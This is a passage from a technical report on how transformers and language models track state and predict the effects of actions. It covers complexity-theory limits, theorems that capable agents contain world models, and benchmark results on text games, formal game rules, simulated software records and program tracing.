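A transformer can draw on the whole text when it answers, so it doesn't need to keep a separate, constantly updated record of seven boxes if the question concerns only one. A bank could likewise store only deposits and withdrawals, add them up whenever a customer asks for the balance, and still keep track of the money. People with a written description in front of them would probably also work out the answer only when asked. Drożdż and Heilbron note that even when people read from start to finish, they often settle for a shallow, "good enough" understanding instead of a detailed model of the situation. This report's standard for Othello is that the right information is present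 and later computation uses it. The contents of the queried box meet that standard, at least just before the answer.

But collecting the sentences that mention a box works only if the model combines them correctly, and the two Llama models often don't. They ignore which box a removal applies to, and the smaller one also neglects the order of events. The sentences that mention a box are also not enough when they don't name the objects. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which person A holds an apple, B holds a banana and C holds nothing. C swaps hands with B, then A with C, then C with A. To work out that C ends up with the banana, a reader has to know what the other person was holding at each swap, and the text names the fruit only at the start.

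A single record of the whole situation also keeps answers consistent, because an object that has one place in the record can't be in two boxes at once. A model that works out each box separately may give conflicting answers about Box 0 and Box 3. Tang and colleagues regard immediate access to any part of the state as the main advantage of a single record.

It seems most reasonable to count assembling the answer on demand as tracking, and to judge it by how well the answers hold up when the events are unusual. By that standard, Code Llama tracks boxes only in texts with ordinary events, and Llama 3.1 70B tracks them in a wider range of texts but still unreliably. A model using this method could also predict the effects of actions. It can treat "suppose Ann now removes the pill from Box 0" as one more sentence and work out the contents of Box 3 from the longer text, but it would make the same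 mistakes with the supposed removal as with a real one.

Choosing an action is harder than answering a question, because the text doesn't end with a question that identifies the relevant box. Someone looking for a key has to think to ask which box it is in and what would happen if they opened that box. A model that works out the state only in response to a question would have to produce those questions itself, either in its activations or in written reasoning.

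## What can be proved about tracking and prediction

Collecting the sentences that mention C isn't enough to solve the apple and banana puzzle, because the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. Theorists have studied whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve problems like this without writing out intermediate steps. Others have asked what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals.

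### Tracking as composition

Three cups stand in a row, A, B and C from left to right. Swapping the two on the left gives B, A, C, and then swapping the two on the right gives B, C, A. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B. Each swap is a permutation, a rule for rearranging the places in the row, and one permutation followed by another is also a permutation. For example, the first pair of swaps moves the left-hand cup to the right-hand end and shifts the other two one place left.

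The current row is also a permutation of the original row, so the transition function is simply composition. If a∘s means "do s, then a", then T(s, a) = a∘s, and after n swaps the state is

$$s_n = a_n \circ a_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ a_1$$

The swaps must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. One person could compose the first four of eight swaps while another composed the last four, and they could then combine their results. If neighboring swaps are composed in pairs, with all the pairs done at the same time, and the results are then paired in the same way, eight swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten.

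*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats all tracking of finitely many states as composing a sequence of updates. The updates need not be reversible, so they can include emptying a box. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) applies the same idea to tracking objects that change places in a video.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

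A transformer does more computation in parallel on a longer text, but its number of layers stays the same. Complexity theorists study the limits of fixed depth using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which switch on when at least a set number of their inputs are on. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve using gates with at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That depth is enough to compose a sequence of swaps by repeatedly combining them in pairs.

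In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal combined this with Barrington's 1989 theorem, which implies that tracking permutations of five objects is NC1-complete. A simple translation therefore turns any problem in NC1 into a question about the order of five objects. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through every possible list of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

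Three or four cups do not raise this difficulty. Mathematicians can break the permutations of four objects down into stages in which order doesn't matter, but they cannot do this for five. (The same algebraic fact explains why equations of the fifth degree have no general formula.)

The theorem is about networks that get every list right, however long. A transformer might still follow five balls perfectly through 50 swaps and fail only on much longer lists. The proof also assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, which allows more precision than real hardware provides. The result depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different, which most complexity theorists believe.

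That conjecture appears to be still open in early December 2026, despite recent AI proofs about the limits of computation. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. OpenAI also proved a lower bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that the matrix bound applies to arithmetic circuits and that nobody has proved one for Boolean circuits, which work on single bits. TC0 and NC1 are classes of Boolean circuits, so neither result shows that they differ.

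Merrill and colleagues proved that tracking a chess position is NC1-complete too, if each move is recorded only by its start and end squares. Their proof places a black rook and four black queens side by side and translates each permutation into a fixed series of moves that rearranges them. Walker and Lyons's larger transformer was almost always right on human games, which is consistent with this proof because those games are short and don't shuffle pieces this way.

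A simple recurrent network can compose permutations with a single layer, because it updates its memory after each one. State-space models such as S4 and the original Mamba also carry a memory forward, but Merrill and colleagues proved that their updates are so restricted that, like transformers, they can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and colleagues also compared three tasks that each had 60 possible states and differed only in the structure of their updates. The first was addition modulo 60. In the second, the order of the updates mattered, but they could still be broken down into simple stages. The third and hardest used the 60 even permutations of five objects. Neither transformers nor state-space models learned the hardest task with a fixed number of layers. Both also had more trouble than the recurrent network with easier tasks, so the conjectured limit can't explain all of their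 difficulties. Walker and Lyons chose recurrent networks with richer updates, which may help explain why their small ones beat a small transformer at chess.

### Shortcuts and learned algorithms

A long history can sometimes be reduced to a short summary. For example, to tell whether repeated presses of a switch have changed a light, a reader needs to know only whether the number of presses is odd or even. Liu and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers can use shortcuts to track the state of any system with finitely many states, with fewer layers than there are steps in a long sequence. The number of layers needs to grow no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length, and for a large class of these systems it doesn't need to grow at all. They also found that ordinary training can produce such shortcuts, but that the learned versions are often unreliable on sequences unlike those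 in training.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by how updates change the state. In the easiest class, updates never overwrite anything, so retrieval is enough. In the second, each update sets a value outright. The third allows limited interaction between variables, and the hardest has no restrictions.

The ordinary box task seems to belong to the class of tasks in which each update sets a value directly. The last sentence that moves the guitar names its destination, so gathering the relevant facts in parallel, as Code Llama did, is a reasonable method.

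In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to read a list of permutations and give the resulting order after each one. The transformers consistently learned one of two algorithms.

The associative algorithm composes permutations in groups. One layer combines neighbouring permutations, the next combines the results, and so on. If each layer doubles the length of the group, five layers can cover 32 permutations.

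The parity-associative algorithm first works out the parity of the total permutation, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce it. This is as easy as tracking the light switch, and it rules out half of the possible orders, or 60 of 120 for five objects. After two swaps, for example, three cups can only be in the orders ABC, BCA or CAB. The network then uses associative composition to choose among the remaining orders. Networks that learned the purely associative algorithm tended to generalise better, and the researchers could steer a network towards either algorithm by first training it on a suitable intermediate task.

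Neither algorithm updates the row one swap at a time, but both can produce the right state. The associative algorithm also computes the combined effect of four swaps, such as "the left-hand cup ends up in the middle", which is the same whatever row they start from. This is closer to a prediction about actions than a decoded board is. But the network computes these effects only for swaps in its input, so this is not evidence that it computes the effects of hypothetical swaps.

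### Writing the state down

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing down the row of balls after each swap. It then needs only the last row and the next swap to produce a new row, which takes few layers. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. Tang and colleagues describe this as moving computation from the layers into the context. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

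This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so only experiments can measure how much written reasoning helps actual models. A model that writes out its reasoning can record the state in that text, so a probe that finds no complete state in its activations would not show that the model had lost track.

Tracking a state requires a much larger record when the actions are uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers shuffles for which only the probability of each permutation is known. A recurrent network can track shuffles of five objects with four numbers if the shuffles are certain. If they are uncertain, a complete record needs a probability for each of the 120 possible orders. Seeing which object is in one position still leaves 24 orders possible.

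### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an approximate transition function, which they call a world model. They define an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other.

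Each goal consists of conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require several conditions in order, and its depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of reaching each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that uses only the agent's choices to compute an estimate P̂ with

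$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an effect with probability 0.8 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. With a failure rate of 0.5, the error is still at most 0.03 at depth 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare effects. For an effect with probability 0.001 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the effect can happen.

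### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose the lock in the room with the box and the key still jams one time in five, and the agent can lock the door again after each try. An examiner who doesn't know how often it jams gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent can press a red button and then has to make the door open at most k times in five tries. Or it can press a blue button and then has to make the door open more than k times. The buttons have no other effect, and any two different actions would do. These are the chances of success:

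| k | Red: at most k openings | Blue: more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | blue |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | blue |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | blue |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | blue |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | red |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | red |

An optimal agent switches from blue to red at k = 4, so the examiner can conclude that the door opens with probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. With 100 tries, the agent switches at k = 80, which narrows the range to 0.794 to 0.804. The examiner only needs to see which button the agent presses first for each goal, not what happens to the door.

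The method also works with imperfect agents. With five tries, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 still has to switch at k = 4, because the wrong button would give it less than half the best possible chance at every value of k.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth they tried, so the theorem gave no guarantee for it. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth the agent could handle well.

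Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that simpler goals are enough. The examiner can ask the agent to choose between a run of openings and a run of jams. One jam has probability 0.2, seven openings in a row have probability 0.21, and eight have probability 0.17. An optimal agent therefore prefers seven openings to one jam, but prefers one jam to eight openings. These two choices show that the probability of opening is between about 0.797 and 0.812. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

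### Why one-step agents escape

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything definite about any transition probability. For example, an agent that has the key and wants the door open at the next step should try the door whether this succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten, because no other action can open it.

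One-step choices only show how actions compare with one another. Any pattern of such choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effect, so the pattern can't show what any action does. The red and blue buttons avoid this problem by making the agent compare two outcomes of the same later action, which takes more than one step.

The result gives some support to Friston's view that looking further ahead requires a richer model. But depth in the theorem is the number of sub-goals, while Friston's temporal depth is a length of time. Richens and colleagues also cite active inference and Safron's theory of consciousness, which assume that agents have world models, and argue that their theorem helps justify this assumption. The theorem supports only that assumption, not any claim about consciousness.

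### Whether the model is inside the agent

The extracted model describes how actions change states, which no board probe does. The procedure also avoids the worry that a probe learns the answer from its labels, because it needs no labelled examples and works the same way for every agent that meets the conditions. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the agent's choices are a function of its activations.

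The theorem shows that information about how often the lock jams is implicit in the agent's behaviour as a whole, not that the agent represents this probability when it chooses. The examiner works out this probability from the agent's responses to many goals, but in each run the agent has to make only one choice. An enormous table listing the right button for every goal would pass the test, although nothing in it would calculate how often the lock jams. Richens and colleagues accept that the theorem does not show how the agent uses the model or whether it plans with it.

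*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses it to motivate training language models to predict what an environment does next. But if the theorem applies to an agent, that agent already has the information needed to predict its environment, however its developers trained it. The theorem does not show that adding explicit prediction would improve the agent's choices.

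A transition function also does not contain everything about causes. If an action leaves a lamp on and a room warm, the function's probabilities may not be enough to determine whether the lamp warmed the room. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

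### Agents that cannot see the state

The original theorem covers only agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. Cifuentes removed both conditions for agents with a failure rate below one half. The rate must be below one half because an agent that chose between two buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing could be learned from its choices.

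The extension leads to the strange result that an agent that meets the condition would reveal how often the lock jams through its choice of button, even in a permanently dark room where every state gives it the same observation. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the real state of the door and set no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can act at random forever and will eventually have tried the door often enough. Its only real decision is which button to press, and it may reach its goal without ever knowing. An agent that had always been in the dark couldn't have learned the right choice from experience, and the theorem doesn't explain how else it could have arrived at that choice.

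This version of the theorem depends heavily on how one defines the goals. If they referred to the agent's observations, an agent in the dark could be optimal without any information about the lock. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, since acting at random would no longer be the best policy.

### Applying the theorems to language models

We cannot use the limit on fixed-depth transformers to predict whether a particular model will lose track of five balls after 20 swaps or after 2,000, especially since people usually let language models write out their reasoning before answering.

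To apply the theorem about capable agents to a language model, someone would have to show that the model reaches a suitable set of long goals nearly as often as any agent could. High average scores on tasks do not establish this, although the small experiment suggests that good average performance may sometimes be enough. The theorem also assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier state, which is false in many real environments. For example, a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

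None of these results proves that a capable agent must track a state it cannot see. In the original theorem, the agent sees the current state at every step, and in Cifuentes's version, acting at random makes tracking unnecessary. So a language model could know well what opening a box does and still lose track of which box holds the key.

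## Asking general-purpose models for the next state

The most direct test of action-conditioned prediction is to describe a situation to a model, name an action and ask for the result. A researcher then compares the model's answer with the output of the program that runs the environment. Because the prompt contains the whole current state, the model doesn't have to work it out from a long history, and its mistakes mostly concern the effects of actions. (Stating the whole situation also stops the action from serving as a clue to hidden facts, which matters for a causal reading of the predictions.)

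*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict environments in text, calls such predictions "explicitly counterfactual". A good score shows that a model can make these predictions when asked, but not whether it makes any without being asked.

### A sink, a cup and 31 text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games, each of which simulates an idea from science or everyday life, such as mixing paint or finding the weight of a cube. A state in these games is a list of about ten objects with their properties and positions. The researchers divided the transition function into two steps:

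$$T(s, a) = F_{\text{env}}\big(F_{\text{act}}(s, a)\big)$$

Here F_act makes the changes that the action causes directly, and F_env makes any further changes that the environment produces by itself. Suppose a player turns on a sink that has an empty cup in it:

| Object | Before | After the action-driven step | After the environment-driven step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | off | on | on |
| Cup in the sink | empty | empty | filled with water |

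A model that predicted only the action-driven step would correctly predict the sink's state but would miss the resulting water, which is usually the purpose of turning on a tap.

The dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions. Wang and colleagues collected them by following a successful run through each game and also trying every other valid action at each step. Many of the transitions therefore come from actions that a sensible player would not take. One example in the prompts is an attempt to eat a dishwasher with a dirty plate. Like the detours in the Manhattan experiments, these cases would be hard for a model that had learned only how successful attempts continue.

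The prompt usually included rules for the actions and objects, written either by one of the games' authors or by a language model with access to the code. GPT-4 had to give either the whole next state or only the changes. It had to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, which left no room for written reasoning. The test used 2,954 of the transitions, with up to ten for each action verb that changed the state and up to ten that did not.

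GPT-4's best scores on state-changing transitions were 77.1% for the action-driven step, 49.7% for the environment-driven step and 59.9% for the whole transition. The table shows its accuracy when given rules written by a language model, so that the two answer formats can be compared.

| Prediction | State changes: whole state | State changes: changes only | No change: whole state | No change: changes only |
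|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-driven step | 76.1% | 75.2% | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| Environment-driven step | 44.1% | 49.7% | 61.9% | 93.8% |
| Whole transition | 59.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 72.2% |

The answer format matters most when nothing changes. A model that lists only changes can then answer with an empty list, while a model that writes out the whole state has to copy every object correctly.

GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were mostly on properties that require arithmetic, such as temperature, or everyday knowledge, such as the focus of a camera. When it had to predict both steps at once, it often left the environment-driven properties unchanged, even when it could predict them separately. A moderate score isn't enough for a simulator, because errors accumulate over many steps. Wang and colleagues point out that at 59.9% accuracy per step, less than 1% of ten-step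 simulations would be correct throughout, assuming that every step changes the state and that errors are independent.

The comparison with people is small and hard to interpret. Four of the paper's authors predicted transitions from the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, and they were right 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4. However, the researchers had chosen the transitions so that GPT-4 would be right on about half of them wherever possible, so the gap partly reflects this selection. The paper is also inconsistent about what the annotators predicted. According to the main text, they predicted only the action-driven step, but according to the results caption, they predicted the whole transition. The experiment shows little more than that people who know the games can predict many of the transitions GPT-4 got wrong.

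### Games with complete written rules

More recent models do much better when the rules are complete and formal. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested four models on 35 games, including chess, checkers, Othello and a Rubik's cube. The prompt gave the rules in a logical language that specifies exactly which facts hold after each move. A separate program computed the correct answers.

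In one task the model received a state and a move and had to give the next state. In another it had to list every legal action. Two longer tasks started from the beginning of the game and asked for the state after five moves. The moves were given in one task, and in the other the model had to choose legal moves itself. An answer counted as exactly right only if it contained every correct fact and no others.

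| Model | Next state | Legal actions | After five given moves | After five moves of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Świechowski and colleagues also measured partial overlap. If Y is the true set of facts and Y′ is the model's, the score is

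$$\frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y \cup Y'|}$$

This measure can make a model look better than it is, because a single move leaves most facts unchanged. Suppose a chess state consisted only of the contents of the 64 squares. An ordinary move changes two squares, so the old and new boards contain 66 distinct facts between them and share 62. A program that ignored the move and returned the old board would score 0.94. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.97 for the next state in chess, but only 15% of its answers were exactly right.

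Exact scoring can also understate how well a model predicts the effects of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 86.3% after one move from the start of the game, about nine points lower than when the prompt gave it the current state. Almost six of those points come from two small versions of checkers, in which its score fell from 100% to zero. The rules of these games list the white squares at the start but don't carry them over to later states, so a correct simulator drops them after the first move. Models often kept them, which is an error in applying the rules but little reason to doubt that a model can tell where a piece goes.

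Accuracy then fell steadily with each further move. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.3% after one move and 73.4% after five. If each additional move carried the 4.4% chance of error from the next-state test, its accuracy after five moves would be about 72%, so its errors over these short sequences are about as frequent as expected from its errors on single moves.

### Familiar names and missing rules

A model might move a rook correctly because it has read a lot about chess, without using the rules in the prompt. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues kept the logical structure of the rules but replaced the names with numbered placeholders such as "term12", unrelated words such as "openvessel" for "cell", or random strings. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct states after five given moves.

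| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop with random strings was not statistically significant, but GPT-OSS 120B gave about four-fifths fewer correct answers. The strongest model could evidently apply unfamiliar rules, while the weaker ones depended much more on recognisable names. Names also mattered more over longer sequences. Placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by nine percentage points after one move and 18 after ten.

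Background knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. The written rules of a game called "farmers" accidentally omit what happens to a player's existing goods when the player acquires goods of another kind. Common sense suggests that the player should lose the old goods, and both Gemini models predicted states as if the rules said so. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes, but it had corrected the rules without mentioning it when making predictions. That correction might help someone using the model in ordinary life, but it leads to wrong predictions of what this game's program would do.

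The opposite problem arises when the prompt leaves out rules that the environment follows. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing the rules lowered GPT-4's best score on state-changing environment-driven steps from 49.7% to 24.4%, while its best score on action-driven steps fell only from 77.1% to 70.8%. Common knowledge includes what a tap does, but not how many degrees a particular stove heats a pan each turn. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a similar difficulty in simulated company systems with hidden parts, where current models often miss effects that spread from one record to another.

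### Software records that change in several places

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated software, such as booking and login systems, that an agent operates by calling tools. Each prompt contained the system's current records, a tool call and the code that carries out the call. The model had to predict the tool's return message and list the changes to the records. The predicted state counted as correct only if applying these changes to the old records gave exactly the true new records.

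In 100 of the 400 cases, the records don't change, and the models got 99–100% of these right. The other 300 involve one to twelve changes each. The table shows the results on those 300 and the average over all 400.

| Model | State correct, reasoning off | State correct, reasoning on | Message correct, reasoning on | State correct in all 400 cases, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 65.7% | 39.0% |
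| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.0% | 24.7% | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 24.0% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 19.7% | 60.7% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.3% | 41.8% |
| GLM-5 | 21.3% | 22.0% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

Most models were much better at predicting the tool's message, which is the next observation, than the next state. A message may report only that the action succeeded, while the code also updates a counter, closes a session and adds an entry to a log. An agent that saw only the message would not notice the updates it had failed to predict until a later action depended on them. MiniMax-M2.7 scored low on messages because it often returned the right sentence without the surrounding data structure, which exact matching counted as wrong.

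The models also sometimes contradicted the information in the prompt. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered that a task was already complete although the records listed it as in progress. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. Three of these models gave supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, as the reason, but the code contained no such restriction. As in the farmers game, these models seem to have predicted what software of this kind usually does.

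### What "no change" cases do to an average

Qwen3.5's overall score of 43.5% in *EnvSimBench* consists of 18.5 points from cases in which something changes and 25 points from cases in which nothing does. A program that always answered "no change" would also get those 25 points. The researchers chose the proportion of unchanging cases, and that choice can alter the average more than the choice of model does. Qwen3.5 would score about 62% if half the cases were unchanging, and more than 92% if nine in ten were, even though it would be no better at predicting changes.

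Tests should still include cases where the state doesn't change, because a model should also be able to predict when an action will have no effect. *EnvSimBench* tests this with 20 cases in which the tool returns an error. But a model can do well on such cases by predicting too few changes everywhere, so researchers need to report results separately for cases with and without changes, as Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both did.

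### Several changes at once

Accuracy falls sharply as the number of changes grows, which Liu and colleagues call a "state-change cliff". In a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, the models got 53–81% of states right with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. The fall is steeper than independent errors would produce. If Gemini 3.1 Pro handled each change independently with its single-change accuracy of 81%, it would get all five right about 35% of the time, but it scored 5%.

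Cases with more changes must therefore also be harder in other ways. Some contain values that nobody could predict. In one example, a tool checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but gave a time that was 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. In another, GPT-5.4 got all four main updates right but failed because it couldn't predict the identifier that the system generated for a new log entry.

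With reasoning off, unguessable values appear in 23–28% of the failures on cases with three or more changes. Excluding these failures would raise GPT-5.4's score on those cases only from 19% to about 25%. Unguessable values make the test unfair in places, but most of the failures have other causes. Often the model leaves out a side effect. When the correct answer included a newly created record or field, the models omitted such additions in 68–79% of their failures.

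A large number of changes doesn't by itself cause failure. When a single call blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, the ten resulting changes all follow one pattern, and the models did well on such cases. In the game-playing study, Świechowski and colleagues identified the ten games in which a move adds or removes the most facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92% when predicting the next state in those ten, not far below its 95.6% for all 35. It made no mistakes in the Rubik's cube game, where one turn moves many coloured faces. The rules of these games specify every consequence explicitly, and none of the answers depends on when a program runs.

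### Following a program step by step

Computer programs can also be used to test prediction, because their instructions determine exactly how the values of their variables change. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models were given the code and an input, but no tools for running the code.

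One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones while updating two counters, a and b, and a total. If the next character is 0, the new a is 1 and the new b is the old a plus the old b. If the character is 1, the new a is the old b and the new b is the old a plus 1. The program then adds the new b to the total. For the string 00110, the state changes like this:

| Character read | a | b | Total |
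|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Each case has four tasks. The model must give the final output for a short run, the final output for a longer one, the values of certain variables partway through a loop in the longer run, and their values just after the loop. The longer input for this program has 1,002 characters. The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were right.

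| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside the loop | State after the loop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
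| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

These tasks are closer to following a long sequence of actions than to predicting the result of one. But the models must apply stated rules to a stated starting situation, so the results are still evidence about whether they can compute a transition function. A single average can hide differences between short and long runs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got more than a third of the states wrong overall, but it was nearly always right on short runs.

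A correct final output doesn't prove that a model followed each step. The longer input in the example repeats "01" 501 times. After k repetitions the total is k(k + 1), so a model could calculate 501 × 502 = 251,502 without following 1,002 updates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot show whether a model simulated each step, used such a formula, or recognized a published program. In a small pilot on 12 difficult programs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 26 of 36 answers right when given a checked rule of this general kind for each program, and 24 without the rules. The rules made no difference under a second answer format.

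The drop from short to long runs is also hard to attribute to length alone. Across all the Python comparisons, giving the same code a longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. But longer inputs often involve larger numbers, different branches of the code and longer answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether errors increased with the total amount of state the model had to follow, and found no evidence of this after accounting for the length of the run and the largest state in it. These measures were strongly correlated, so the analysis can't rule out such an effect.

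### The effect of written reasoning

On the program tasks, turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 50 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 33 for Qwen3.8. The requested answer format left no room for intermediate steps, so a model with reasoning off had to produce the result almost immediately. The gains are consistent with the mathematical results on written reasoning.

The size of the gain is a rough measure, though. Companies use different amounts of computation for their "high" settings, and the "off" setting for GPT-5.6 Sol was its provider's minimal reasoning level. More reasoning also gives a model more chances to check its arithmetic or find a formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of tracking the state in writing.

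In *EnvSimBench*, by contrast, only DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more than three points from reasoning on the state-changing cases, and GPT-5.4's score did not change. With reasoning on, the seven models' scores lay within six points of one another. This suggests that the cases contain obstacles that extra reasoning doesn't remove, such as times and identifiers that a model can't guess. Omitted side effects should be easier to fix, since a model could find them by reading the code more carefully. Liu and colleagues published only overall scores for this part of their study, so the effect of reasoning on particular kinds of error is unclear.

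The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.6% on games and the 19–25% in *EnvSimBench* doesn't show that models understand games but not software, because the models, the answer formats and the predictability of the correct answers all differ. The game-playing study also didn't vary how much the models reasoned. Its prompts prohibited explanations in the answer, but a reasoning model could still work through the problem before answering.

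### Other ways to score a prediction

Exact matching is objective, but it works best when each state has only one correct description. *From Word to World* (2025) uses it for five text environments and treats the score for one of them as a lower bound, because different sentences can describe the same state. "The key is on the table" and "there is a key on the table" should both count. (Models fine-tuned on recorded transitions do far better on exact matching in structured games than models that researchers only prompt.)

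*R-WoM* (2025) uses an easier method, in which a model sees a computer screen's current content and an action, then picks the next observation from two candidates. Models were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The wrong candidate is the most similarly worded observation from the same sequence of actions, so it shows another moment in the task rather than the result of a different action.

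Some researchers use a language model to judge predictions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), the judge compares each prediction with what happened and decides whether it captures the action's effect on the world. A prediction that adds events that did not occur counts as wrong, so a model can't succeed by listing everything that might happen. This method doesn't penalise differences in wording or timestamps, but it depends on the judge's understanding.

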